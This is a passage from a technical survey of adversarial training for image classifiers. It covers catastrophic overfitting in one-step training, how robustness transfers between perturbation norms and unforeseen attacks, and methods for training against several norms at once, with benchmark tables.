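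This is only a correlation. The measurement uses attacked images, and a collapsed network misclassifies nearly all of them, so the low score could result from the collapse. Networks with ordinary training also have low sharing scores.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data, and the network learns to give a particular answer whenever it sees that pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the changes FGSM makes to inputs contain a faint pattern for each class, which the network learns to use as a shortcut to the label. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found.

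They tested the idea by keeping a running average of the attack's direction for each class and penalising the network when new changes resembled that average. At a budget of 16/255, random-start training without the penalty ended with zero accuracy under PGD. With the penalty, the network did not collapse, and its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 21.0%. The penalty had the same effect with other networks and on CIFAR-100.

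This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may also work by making the attacks more varied. In their measurements, the changes for different classes overlapped almost completely after a collapse. This fits the theory less well, because the changes should be easy to tell apart if each class had a strong pattern of its own. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the class patterns as weak.

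They also found that collapsed networks have a few unusually large weights. Penalising these weights prevented collapse in all three runs of each method they tested on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that a single filter can distort the loss.

During training, Pan kept a running average of past weights alongside the current weights. A network with the averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under ten-step PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the current ones and ran a new attack on the network at each step. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value along this path, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

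This suggests a simple repair, which is to replace the current weights with their average when the PGD check is triggered. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the repair, and none collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the repair averaged 50.45%. As Pan acknowledges, four runs are too few to show that collapse has become rare. The reset can also come too late. When the check's threshold was 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.94%.

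These explanations are mostly compatible, since a network could drift away from shared features and towards a shortcut without much change in its training loss. They differ on whether training pushes the network towards the collapse. A shortcut that makes attacked images easier to classify should lower the loss, so training would favour it. In Pan's account, collapsing does not improve the training loss, and the network collapses through random drift.

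The evidence for pure drift is weaker when training uses plain FGSM. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on FGSM examples doubled during the collapse, which suggests that the collapse improved performance on the training objective. Pan's training used heavy label smoothing, which keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for ideal answers, so a real improvement can look small as a percentage. Pan also found that resetting to the average did not rescue plain FGSM training. Pan attributes this to a steady drift in one direction that eventually moves the average too, and a shortcut would produce such a drift.

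### One-step methods compared with PGD training

Every method in Pan and Yao's benchmark uses the same network design, 100 epochs of training and no additional images. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the training time on CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
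| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 117 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 116 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 | 26.3 | 19.6 | 44 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 49 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 32 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 32 |
| FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 33 |

LIET removes label information from training, FGSM-PGI uses information from earlier attacks to initialise each new one, and NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images.

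Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The one-step methods average their weights, so the fair comparison is with PGD training that does too. Compared with that version, LIET scores half a point lower on CIFAR-10, in little more than a third of the time, and about the same on the other two datasets. Pan's method with weight resetting reaches 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly above PGD training, in roughly half the time.

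The scores only partly reflect collapses, because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM training scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10, although it collapsed around epoch 20 in all three of Pan's runs under the same conditions. Even with this selection, ELLE, which penalises a curved loss, averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack. The standard deviation under AutoAttack was 25 points, about what two normal runs and one near zero would give.

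The benchmark covers only one budget, and larger ones are harder. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues found that random-start FGSM and GradAlign both ended with zero accuracy under AutoAttack in all three runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported that GradAlign prevented collapse at large budgets. Differences in the training schedule or the strength of the GradAlign penalty could explain the disagreement. NuAT remained stable and scored 18.1%, while the best method with the penalty on large weights scored 22.2%. Zhao and colleagues did not include a PGD-trained network, so their results do not show how far these methods fall short of multi-step training at that budget.

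One-step training can also fail at a budget of 8/255 on some datasets. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM and the method of Lin and colleagues each reached 1.9% accuracy, while SORA reached 35.5%. SORA had used its maximum step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10, but it kept adjusting the step on PathMNIST. When Teymourian and colleagues removed this adjustment, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random variation between pixels instead lowered it only to 45.4%. They also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets.

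## Testing a model on kinds of attack it was not trained on

PGD training and the better one-step methods protect a model against one perturbation set, usually small ℓ∞ changes. Researchers have tested such models on other perturbations, including changes bounded in other norms, warped images and artificial snow. The models usually resist these attacks better than undefended models do, but much less well than they resist the attack used in training.

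### How far one norm covers another

On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 each allow changes that the other forbids. The same can be true of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets. Shifting all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 size of 96, far above an ℓ1 budget of 10. But that ℓ1 budget lets an attacker move ten values across their whole range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

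The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sets do overlap, and the overlap determines what resistance to one guarantees against the other. For an image with d values:

- Resistance to every ℓ2 change up to r guarantees resistance to every ℓ∞ change up to r/√d.
- Resistance to every ℓ∞ change up to ε guarantees resistance to every ℓ2 change up to ε.

With r = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, r/√d is 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Perfect ℓ2 robustness at this usual budget would therefore guarantee resistance to ℓ∞ changes only up to a bit more than a quarter of the usual 8/255. Perfect ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255 would guarantee resistance to ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual budget, because an attacker could put a larger ℓ2 change entirely into one input value and exceed the ℓ∞ limit.

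A trained model may also resist changes outside this overlap if what it learned generalises to them. Researchers cannot tell from the geometry whether it does, so they have to test the model on those changes.

### Thirty-two attacks on ImageNet

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on 100 classes of ImageNet and used five perturbation types. Three were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes to the pixels. The fourth altered the frequency coefficients that JPEG uses to store an image, with a limit on how much any coefficient could change. The fifth, elastic deformation, warped the image by moving its pixels along a smooth pattern, with a limit on how far they could move.

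Each type of attack came in six or seven sizes, for 32 attacks in all. Kang and colleagues trained models on each type at a range of sizes and tested every model on every attack. Each attack tried to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong label. Attacks ran for 10 steps in training and 50 in tests, except elastic deformation, which ran for 30 steps in training and 100 in tests.

Robustness to elastic deformation transferred poorly to other attacks. Models trained on elastic deformations did better against elastic attacks than against other types, but that alone could just mean the chosen elastic attacks were weaker. Training on larger deformations, with ε of 4 or more, generally raised accuracy against large elastic deformations but lowered it against all other attacks. This is stronger evidence, because the choice of test sizes could not explain both changes. Tramèr and Boneh mention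 a similar case, in which greater robustness to ℓ∞ noise sometimes came with less robustness to rotations and shifts.

Kang and colleagues were not confident that their elastic attack found the worst deformations, even with the extra steps. So the models' true accuracy under elastic attack may be lower than measured, but this does not affect the losses on the other attack types.

Training on ℓ2 changes transferred best. Compared with ℓ∞ training at matching sizes, it gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all other attacks.

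Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of test sizes can mislead. When they deliberately tested some types of attack over a stronger range of sizes than others, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked more powerful than in the full results. Comparing types at only one size each can therefore make transfer look better or worse than it is.

### Transfer between ℓ∞ and ℓ2

The same group then built a benchmark that adjusts for the strength of each attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues compare a model with models trained specifically on the attack in question. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

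UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under A) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on A)

UAR stands for Unforeseen Attack Robustness. A score of 50 against an attack means that the model classifies half as many attacked images correctly as models trained on that attack do.

The benchmark averages this score over six attacks that developers are not supposed to use in training: ℓ1 changes, elastic deformation, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the image with a striped texture. The table gives some of the results, with budgets on a scale of 0 to 255.

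| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
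| ℓ2, ε = 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Robustness clearly transferred between ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Training on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 raised the ℓ2 score from 17.2 to 73.6, and training on ℓ2 changes of up to 4800 raised the ℓ∞ score from 7.3 to 80.4.

Much of the protection that ℓ2 training gives against ℓ∞ attacks comes from overlap between the two sets of allowed changes. These images have 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), so an ℓ2 limit of 4800 allows every change with an ℓ∞ size up to 4800/√150528, or about 12. The ℓ∞ test used sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the ℓ2 limit used in training already allowed every change at the first four sizes.

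It cannot account for the transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, because an ℓ∞ budget of 4 guarantees resistance only to ℓ2 changes up to 4. The model must also have resisted many changes it was not trained on, probably because ℓ2 attacks tend to spread their changes over many pixels. An ℓ2 change of 1200 spread evenly would move each value by only about 3, which is within the ℓ∞ limit.

Larger ℓ∞ budgets reduced this transfer. As ε increased from 4 to 32, the ℓ∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so a developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have seen an improvement. But the ℓ2 score fell from 73.6 to 41.9, and the average on the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Clean accuracy fell by only about a sixth, which cannot explain the 43% fall in the ℓ2 score.

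The best average score on the six other attacks was 50.7, about half the score achieved by training on each attack itself. ℓ2 training improved the scores on all six except fog.

### When a weak attack looks like transfer

A model may also score well on another norm because the test attack was too weak. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network resisted ℓ2 attacks as well. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 4.0 for ℓ2. Their ℓ∞-trained network classified 92.8% of images correctly under ℓ2 PGD, but none under a stronger ℓ2 attack.

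Adversarial training can make the loss so flat around an image that the gradient gives PGD little guidance. Li and colleagues' attack adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy, and steps in the average direction:

g = average of ∇ₓL(θ, x + d, y) over random noise d

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · g/‖g‖₂)

The thresholds in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network may help explain why adding noise works. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 4.0 can turn up to 16 pixels from black to white, but the gradient for a pixel below the threshold is zero, so it doesn't show which ones to change. Noise pushes some pixels over the threshold, where the gradient reveals their effect.

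Li and colleagues acknowledged that an ℓ2 budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST. When they halved it, the attack still reduced accuracy to 41%.

The network trained on ℓ2 changes failed against ℓ∞ changes without any special attack, scoring 97.0% under ℓ2 PGD and 0.4% under ℓ∞ PGD. An MNIST image has 784 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 4.0 includes every ℓ∞ change up to 4/√784, or about 0.14. The ℓ∞ test allowed changes up to 0.3, about twice as much.

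Li and colleagues did not find similar results on CIFAR-10. They suggested that training had not flattened the loss enough on these more complex images. The evidence against transfer between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 is therefore much stronger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

### A wider set of unforeseen attacks

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a heavily revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The new benchmark has nineteen attacks outside the usual pixel norms, eighteen of them new. Each attack produces its altered image with a function

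x′ = A(x, δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is a list of settings for a visual effect instead of a direct change to the pixels. In the snow attack, for example, δ sets the brightness of each snowflake. PGD searches for the settings that do the most harm.

The main score uses eight of the attacks:

- Wood overlays rings like those in a tree trunk.
- Glitch splits the image into horizontal bars and shifts their colours.
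- Kaleidoscope adds coloured shapes.
- Pixel makes parts of the image blocky.
- JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor are similar to the attacks in the 2019 version.

The score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is the average accuracy under these eight attacks at medium strength. UA2 figures are not comparable with the 2019 scores, which are divided by the accuracy that dedicated training could achieve. UA2 is also more lenient than union accuracy, since the attacker cannot choose the most harmful of the eight attacks for each image.

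The table gives accuracy in per cent for three ResNet-50 networks on all ImageNet classes. The ℓ∞-trained network used a budget of 8/255, and the ℓ2-trained network a budget of 5 for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Test | Undefended | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
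| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Both kinds of training helped only modestly. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 38.9% under ℓ∞ PGD and averaged 10.0% on the other attacks. Both trained networks failed almost completely against the kaleidoscope and Gabor attacks.

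Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because its UA2 is higher. But for these two networks, the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages would be 10.4% for ℓ∞ training and 10.2% for ℓ2 training. The 2019 experiments support ℓ2 training more broadly, since it did better on every attack type except ℓ∞.

The attacks left most images recognisable to people, despite the models' low scores. In a multiple-choice test with four raters per image, people chose the correct label for 91.2% of attacked images and 95.4% of clean ones. Glitch was the hardest attack for people, who labelled 80.2% of its images correctly.

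The search for harmful settings lowers accuracy much more than the visual effects themselves do. The undefended ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy on the eight effects with random settings and 1.6% after the search. With random settings, the ℓ2-trained network averaged 43.2%, lower than the undefended network, partly because it is less accurate on clean images. Adversarial training on one type of attack thus raised worst-case accuracy on other types but lowered average-case accuracy.

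Transfer was stronger on CIFAR-10, where Kaufmann and colleagues ran similar tests. ℓ∞ training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 7.4% to 39.8%. A similar form of ℓ∞ training scored 41.4% alone and 47.4% when combined with PixMix, which blends training images with complex patterns. PixMix alone scored 15.0%, so most of the protection came from adversarial training.

### High scores without adversarial training

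Some large, modern networks did well on UA2 without adversarial training. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, had the highest score in the main results, at 27.7%. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 19.2%, although ℓ∞ PGD made it misclassify every image. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a network can resist unforeseen attacks without being robust to attacks bounded in the usual norms.

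DINOv2 may be less robust to snow, wood and the other UA2 effects than its accuracy suggests, because the UA2 attacks rely on ordinary PGD. Under ordinary ℓ∞ PGD at 4/255, its accuracy was 15.3%, which would be remarkable for a network with no adversarial training. The two stronger versions of PGD in AutoAttack reduced it to zero, even at 2/255. On the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, they lowered accuracy at 4/255 only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

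A better network and adversarial training seem to help separately, so these networks do not show that adversarial training has become unnecessary. A ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scored 9.7% with ordinary training, while a ConvNeXt-base of the same size trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 22.3%.

### Re-evaluations of published models in 2026

The benchmarks above mostly test ResNet-50s. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, nearly all much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' original model. The ten models' ℓ∞ accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 43.21% to 71.07%. Talluri reports that accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than ℓ∞ accuracy, and accuracy on each model's worst norm was 23.5 points lower. ℓ1 attacks reduced accuracy the most.

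A drop is plausible, because ℓ1 attacks can make large changes to a few pixels, which a small ℓ∞ budget excludes. The size of the drop is much less certain. It depends heavily on the budgets, and Talluri lists four or five for each norm without stating which ones produced the 23.5 points. With a large enough ℓ1 budget, any model would fail. Talluri also gives no table of each model's accuracy in each norm. The abstract calls 23.5 points the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, but the results give that gap as 11.2 points.

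Talluri used only one ℓ1 attack and two older ℓ2 attacks, so stronger attacks could lower the scores. The worst-norm figure is also the accuracy under one norm for the whole test set, so union accuracy could be lower still. *AUTO-ART* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and until someone repeats the test with stated budgets, 23.5 points is only a rough indication that the newer models still have this weakness.

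Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. Worst-case performance is a severe test because a model's worst result may come from one very strong attack.

Scionis and colleagues used a more reliable method in their 2026 comparison of defences. Each attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, rather than working within a fixed budget. The results show robust accuracy at every budget, so the outcome does not depend on one badly chosen budget. They covered the ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms (ℓ0 counts how many values the attacker changes) and combined several attacks for each. Their largest ensemble of ℓ1 attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models they had set aside for testing.

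Rankings changed a lot even within a single norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget varied. The model that looks safest at RobustBench's standard budget may therefore be a poor choice against an attacker who can make larger changes of the same type.

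## Training on several kinds of attack at once

A network trained on one type of perturbation usually resists other types only partly, so an obvious remedy is to train on several. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks this way. The networks resisted each type in the mixture reasonably well, but less well than a network trained on that type alone.

### Two recipes

Both of their recipes start by running a separate attack for each of n perturbation types on every training image. Let Aᵢ(x) be the altered image that attack i produces. The "max" recipe trains only on the altered image with the highest loss:

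minimise over θ the average of maxᵢ L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y)

The "avg" recipe trains on all of them:

minimise over θ the average of (1/n) · Σᵢ L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y)

Suppose an image has a loss of 1.2 under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.4 under the ℓ1 attack. "Max" training updates the model to lower the 1.2 and does not use the ℓ1 version of that image. "Avg" training updates the model to lower the mean, 0.8, so an improvement on either version counts equally. "Max" training therefore targets union accuracy, while "avg" training targets the average of the separate robust accuracies.

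Each additional type of attack requires another multi-step attack on every image, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of types. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used ten steps for the ℓ∞ attack and twenty for the ℓ1 attack. Training on both therefore takes thirty gradient computations per image before each update, three times as many as training on ℓ∞ alone.

The ℓ1 attack needed more steps because ordinary PGD is inefficient in that norm. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the entry with the largest gradient, as in the two-pixel example, where the attacker changed only b, so attacking an image with thousands of entries would take many steps. Tramèr and Boneh's attack, SLIDE, changes every entry whose gradient is among the largest few per cent. At 1%, it changes about 31 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 entries at each step. When they kept this percentage fixed during training, the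 network overfitted and did not become robust in general, so they drew it at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, half the usual size, and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in ℓ1. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
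| Clean images | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| "Avg" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| "Max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The network trained with "max" had a union accuracy of 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the ℓ∞-trained network. It beat the ℓ1-trained network by only 8 percentage points, because that network already had considerable resistance to these small ℓ∞ changes. The 1.7-point difference between "max" and "avg" could be due to chance, since only 1,000 test images were used.

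The "max" network was less accurate against each attack than the network trained on that attack alone, by 5.3 points for ℓ∞ and 3.7 points for ℓ1. A network that matched both of those networks on their own attacks could have reached a union accuracy of up to 66.2%, the lower of their two scores. The "max" network's union accuracy was about five points below that.

Training on ℓ∞ changes together with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels gave similar results. Union accuracy was 8.7% for the ℓ∞-trained network and zero for a network trained only on rotations and shifts. "Max" training raised it to 65.7% and "avg" training to 65.2%, compared with a ceiling of 71.0%.

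In this case, a network could in principle achieve the best possible average accuracy over the two attack types. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black areas at its edges, so a network could answer as the rotation-trained specialist would when it detects these areas, and as the ℓ∞-trained specialist would otherwise. Its average accuracy would be about 77%, but "avg" training reached only 73.0%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the failure to find this solution may point to a limitation of adversarial training itself.

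They also found that the networks tend to classify the same images correctly under both types of attack. If the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks had succeeded independently of each other, the "max" network's union accuracy would have been about 41% (0.657 × 0.625) instead of 61.1%. Some images seem easier to classify robustly whatever the perturbation type. Both mixed networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they had probably memorised many of these images instead of learning features that resist both attacks.

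### The failure on MNIST

MNIST is the simpler dataset, and separate networks can resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes there. Tramèr and Boneh could not get one network to resist all three well. They traced part of the problem to the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues had found in the first layer of their ℓ∞-trained network. A typical filter computes

1.34 · max(0, x − 0.3)

where x is the value of a pixel. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past this threshold. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can, but the filter's gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD cannot tell which pixels to brighten. During mixed training, PGD therefore produces mostly harmless ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. The network classifies them correctly, the training loss is low, and the updates do not remove the thresholds.

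Li and colleagues had attributed PGD's weakness against this kind of network to a flat loss. Tramèr and Boneh's account also explains why PGD works well against the same network in ℓ∞. Almost no pixel crosses a threshold within the ℓ∞ budget, so the loss has no jumps and PGD can follow its small gradient.

To expose the masking, they added attacks that need only the model's answers. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong. The Pointwise Attack resets altered pixels to their original values as long as the answer stays wrong. In the table, the "all" columns count an image as correct only if every attack in that norm failed, including those that don't use gradients.

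| Training | ℓ∞, all | ℓ1, SLIDE | ℓ1, all | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, all | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1 | 66.9 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4 | 70.4 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| "Avg" | 76.7 | 66.3 | 53.9 | 77.7 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| "Max" | 71.7 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 75.7 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

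As in Li and colleagues' tests, the ℓ∞-trained network only appeared to resist ℓ2 attacks. It scored 78.1% under ℓ2 PGD but 11.3% under all the ℓ2 attacks, slightly above the undefended network's 8.5%. The mixed networks had a milder version of the same weakness. The "max" network scored 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD and 56.0% under all the ℓ2 attacks, and its union accuracy was 52.4%, compared with a ceiling of 71.8%.

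Networks mask their gradients in one-step training, where the attack is weak, but training on a strong multi-step attack does not guarantee that they won't. Here the training attacks took 40 steps in ℓ∞ and 100 in the other two norms, and masking still appeared.

Training on ℓ2 changes alone did not cause this problem. The ℓ2-trained network could have lowered its loss on PGD examples further by learning thresholds, since the ℓ∞-trained network beat it under ℓ2 PGD by 78.1% to 74.7%. Its solution was worse for the training problem but held up much better under other attacks. The ℓ∞ examples in the mixture seem to lead training to the thresholds.

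Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that need no gradients, or extending mathematical proofs of robustness to several perturbation types. Both would take far more computation. Mixing attacks worked better on MNIST when they combined ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts. "Max" training reached a union accuracy of 83.8%, compared with an upper bound of 91.4%.

### Choosing the norm at every step

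Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that separate attacks search too narrowly, because each one ignores the changes that the other norms allow. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the norms in a single search. At each step, the attack does the following:

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
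2. Take an ℓ∞ step, an ℓ2 step and an ℓ1 step from that image, and project each result onto the permitted set for its norm.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

The search can switch norms along the way, and its result always lies in at least one of the permitted sets. Each step computes the loss three times but needs only one gradient, because all three candidates use the same one. Training takes roughly twice as long as with a single norm, compared with about three times as long for "max" and "avg".

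On MNIST, with the same budgets that Tramèr and Boneh used, Maini and colleagues measured a union accuracy of 58.4% for MSD, 42.1% for "max" training and 34.9% for "avg" training. The MSD network had fewer threshold filters, which fits the explanation above. Maini and colleagues' figure for "max" is about ten points lower than the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh reported for the same training method and network design, so part of MSD's advantage may come from differences in training and testing.

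MSD was also easier to tune. Maini and colleagues trained many MNIST networks with different settings. Only 10% of the settings for "max" gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%. Nearly all the networks exceeded 50% against gradient-based attacks, and one gradient-free attack caused most of the drop in union accuracy. A developer who chose settings by PGD accuracy alone would therefore have had little chance of finding the best ones.

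On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. MSD reached 47.0%, "avg" 40.6% and "max" 34.9%. Later experiments did not reproduce these differences.

### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, reduced the computation further by leaving ℓ2 attacks out of training. They argue that a model resistant to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes should also be resistant to ℓ2 changes.

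The permitted sets alone do not justify this. With budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 12 in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, every ℓ2 change up to 0.22 lies inside one of the two sets, but the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. For a linear model, however, the guarantee reaches much further. Let m be the model's margin on an image, ‖w‖₁ the sum of its absolute weights and ‖w‖∞ the largest of them. The worst ℓ∞ change lowers the margin by ε∞‖w‖₁, and the worst ℓ1 change lowers it by ε₁‖w‖∞. If the model resists both, then

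‖w‖₁ < m/ε∞ and ‖w‖∞ < m/ε₁

The squared ℓ2 length of the weights is never more than ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞, so

‖w‖₂ < m / √(ε₁ · ε∞)

The worst ℓ2 change of size r lowers the margin by r‖w‖₂. The model therefore resists every ℓ2 change up to

r = √(ε₁ · ε∞)

For the CIFAR-10 budgets this is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, which is comfortably above 0.5.

Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested whether the rule still roughly holds for them. They fine-tuned a network with each of several pairs of budgets that had the same product, from 16/255 in ℓ∞ and 6 in ℓ1 to 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 24 in ℓ1. Depending on the pair, the two sets alone cover ℓ2 changes up to a size of 0.13 to 0.44, but the resulting networks resisted ℓ2 changes about equally well, as the rule predicts.

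In extreme-norm training (E-AT), each batch of images gets either an ℓ∞ attack or an ℓ1 attack. During fine-tuning, the probability of choosing a norm is its share of the recent errors:

probability of ℓ1 = error under ℓ1 / (error under ℓ1 + error under ℓ∞)

If the network currently fails on 60% of images under ℓ1 attacks and 40% under ℓ∞ attacks, 60% of the batches use the ℓ1 attack. Union accuracy depends mostly on the norm where the network is weakest, and this rule gives that norm more training.

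Croce and Hein compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 for all of them and budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The table gives percentage accuracy after training from scratch, averaged over three runs. The times come from fine-tuning runs, also with ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 151 |
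| One random norm per batch | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |
| "Max" | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |

MSD's large lead over "max" has vanished. A likely reason is that Maini and colleagues trained with a weak ℓ1 attack. Their network trained on ℓ1 changes alone scored 7.9% under their full set of ℓ1 attacks, while Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network scored 59.5%. "Max" depends on each separate attack being strong, so a weak ℓ1 attack would have lowered its score.

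E-AT comes within two points of "max" in about a third of the time. Its models never train on ℓ2 changes, but they resist them as well as models trained with "max" or MSD do, which is good evidence for the geometric argument. Madaan and colleagues (2021) draw one of the three norms at random for each batch, which is just as fast but loses another two points. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses this approach.

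### Adding norms to a trained network

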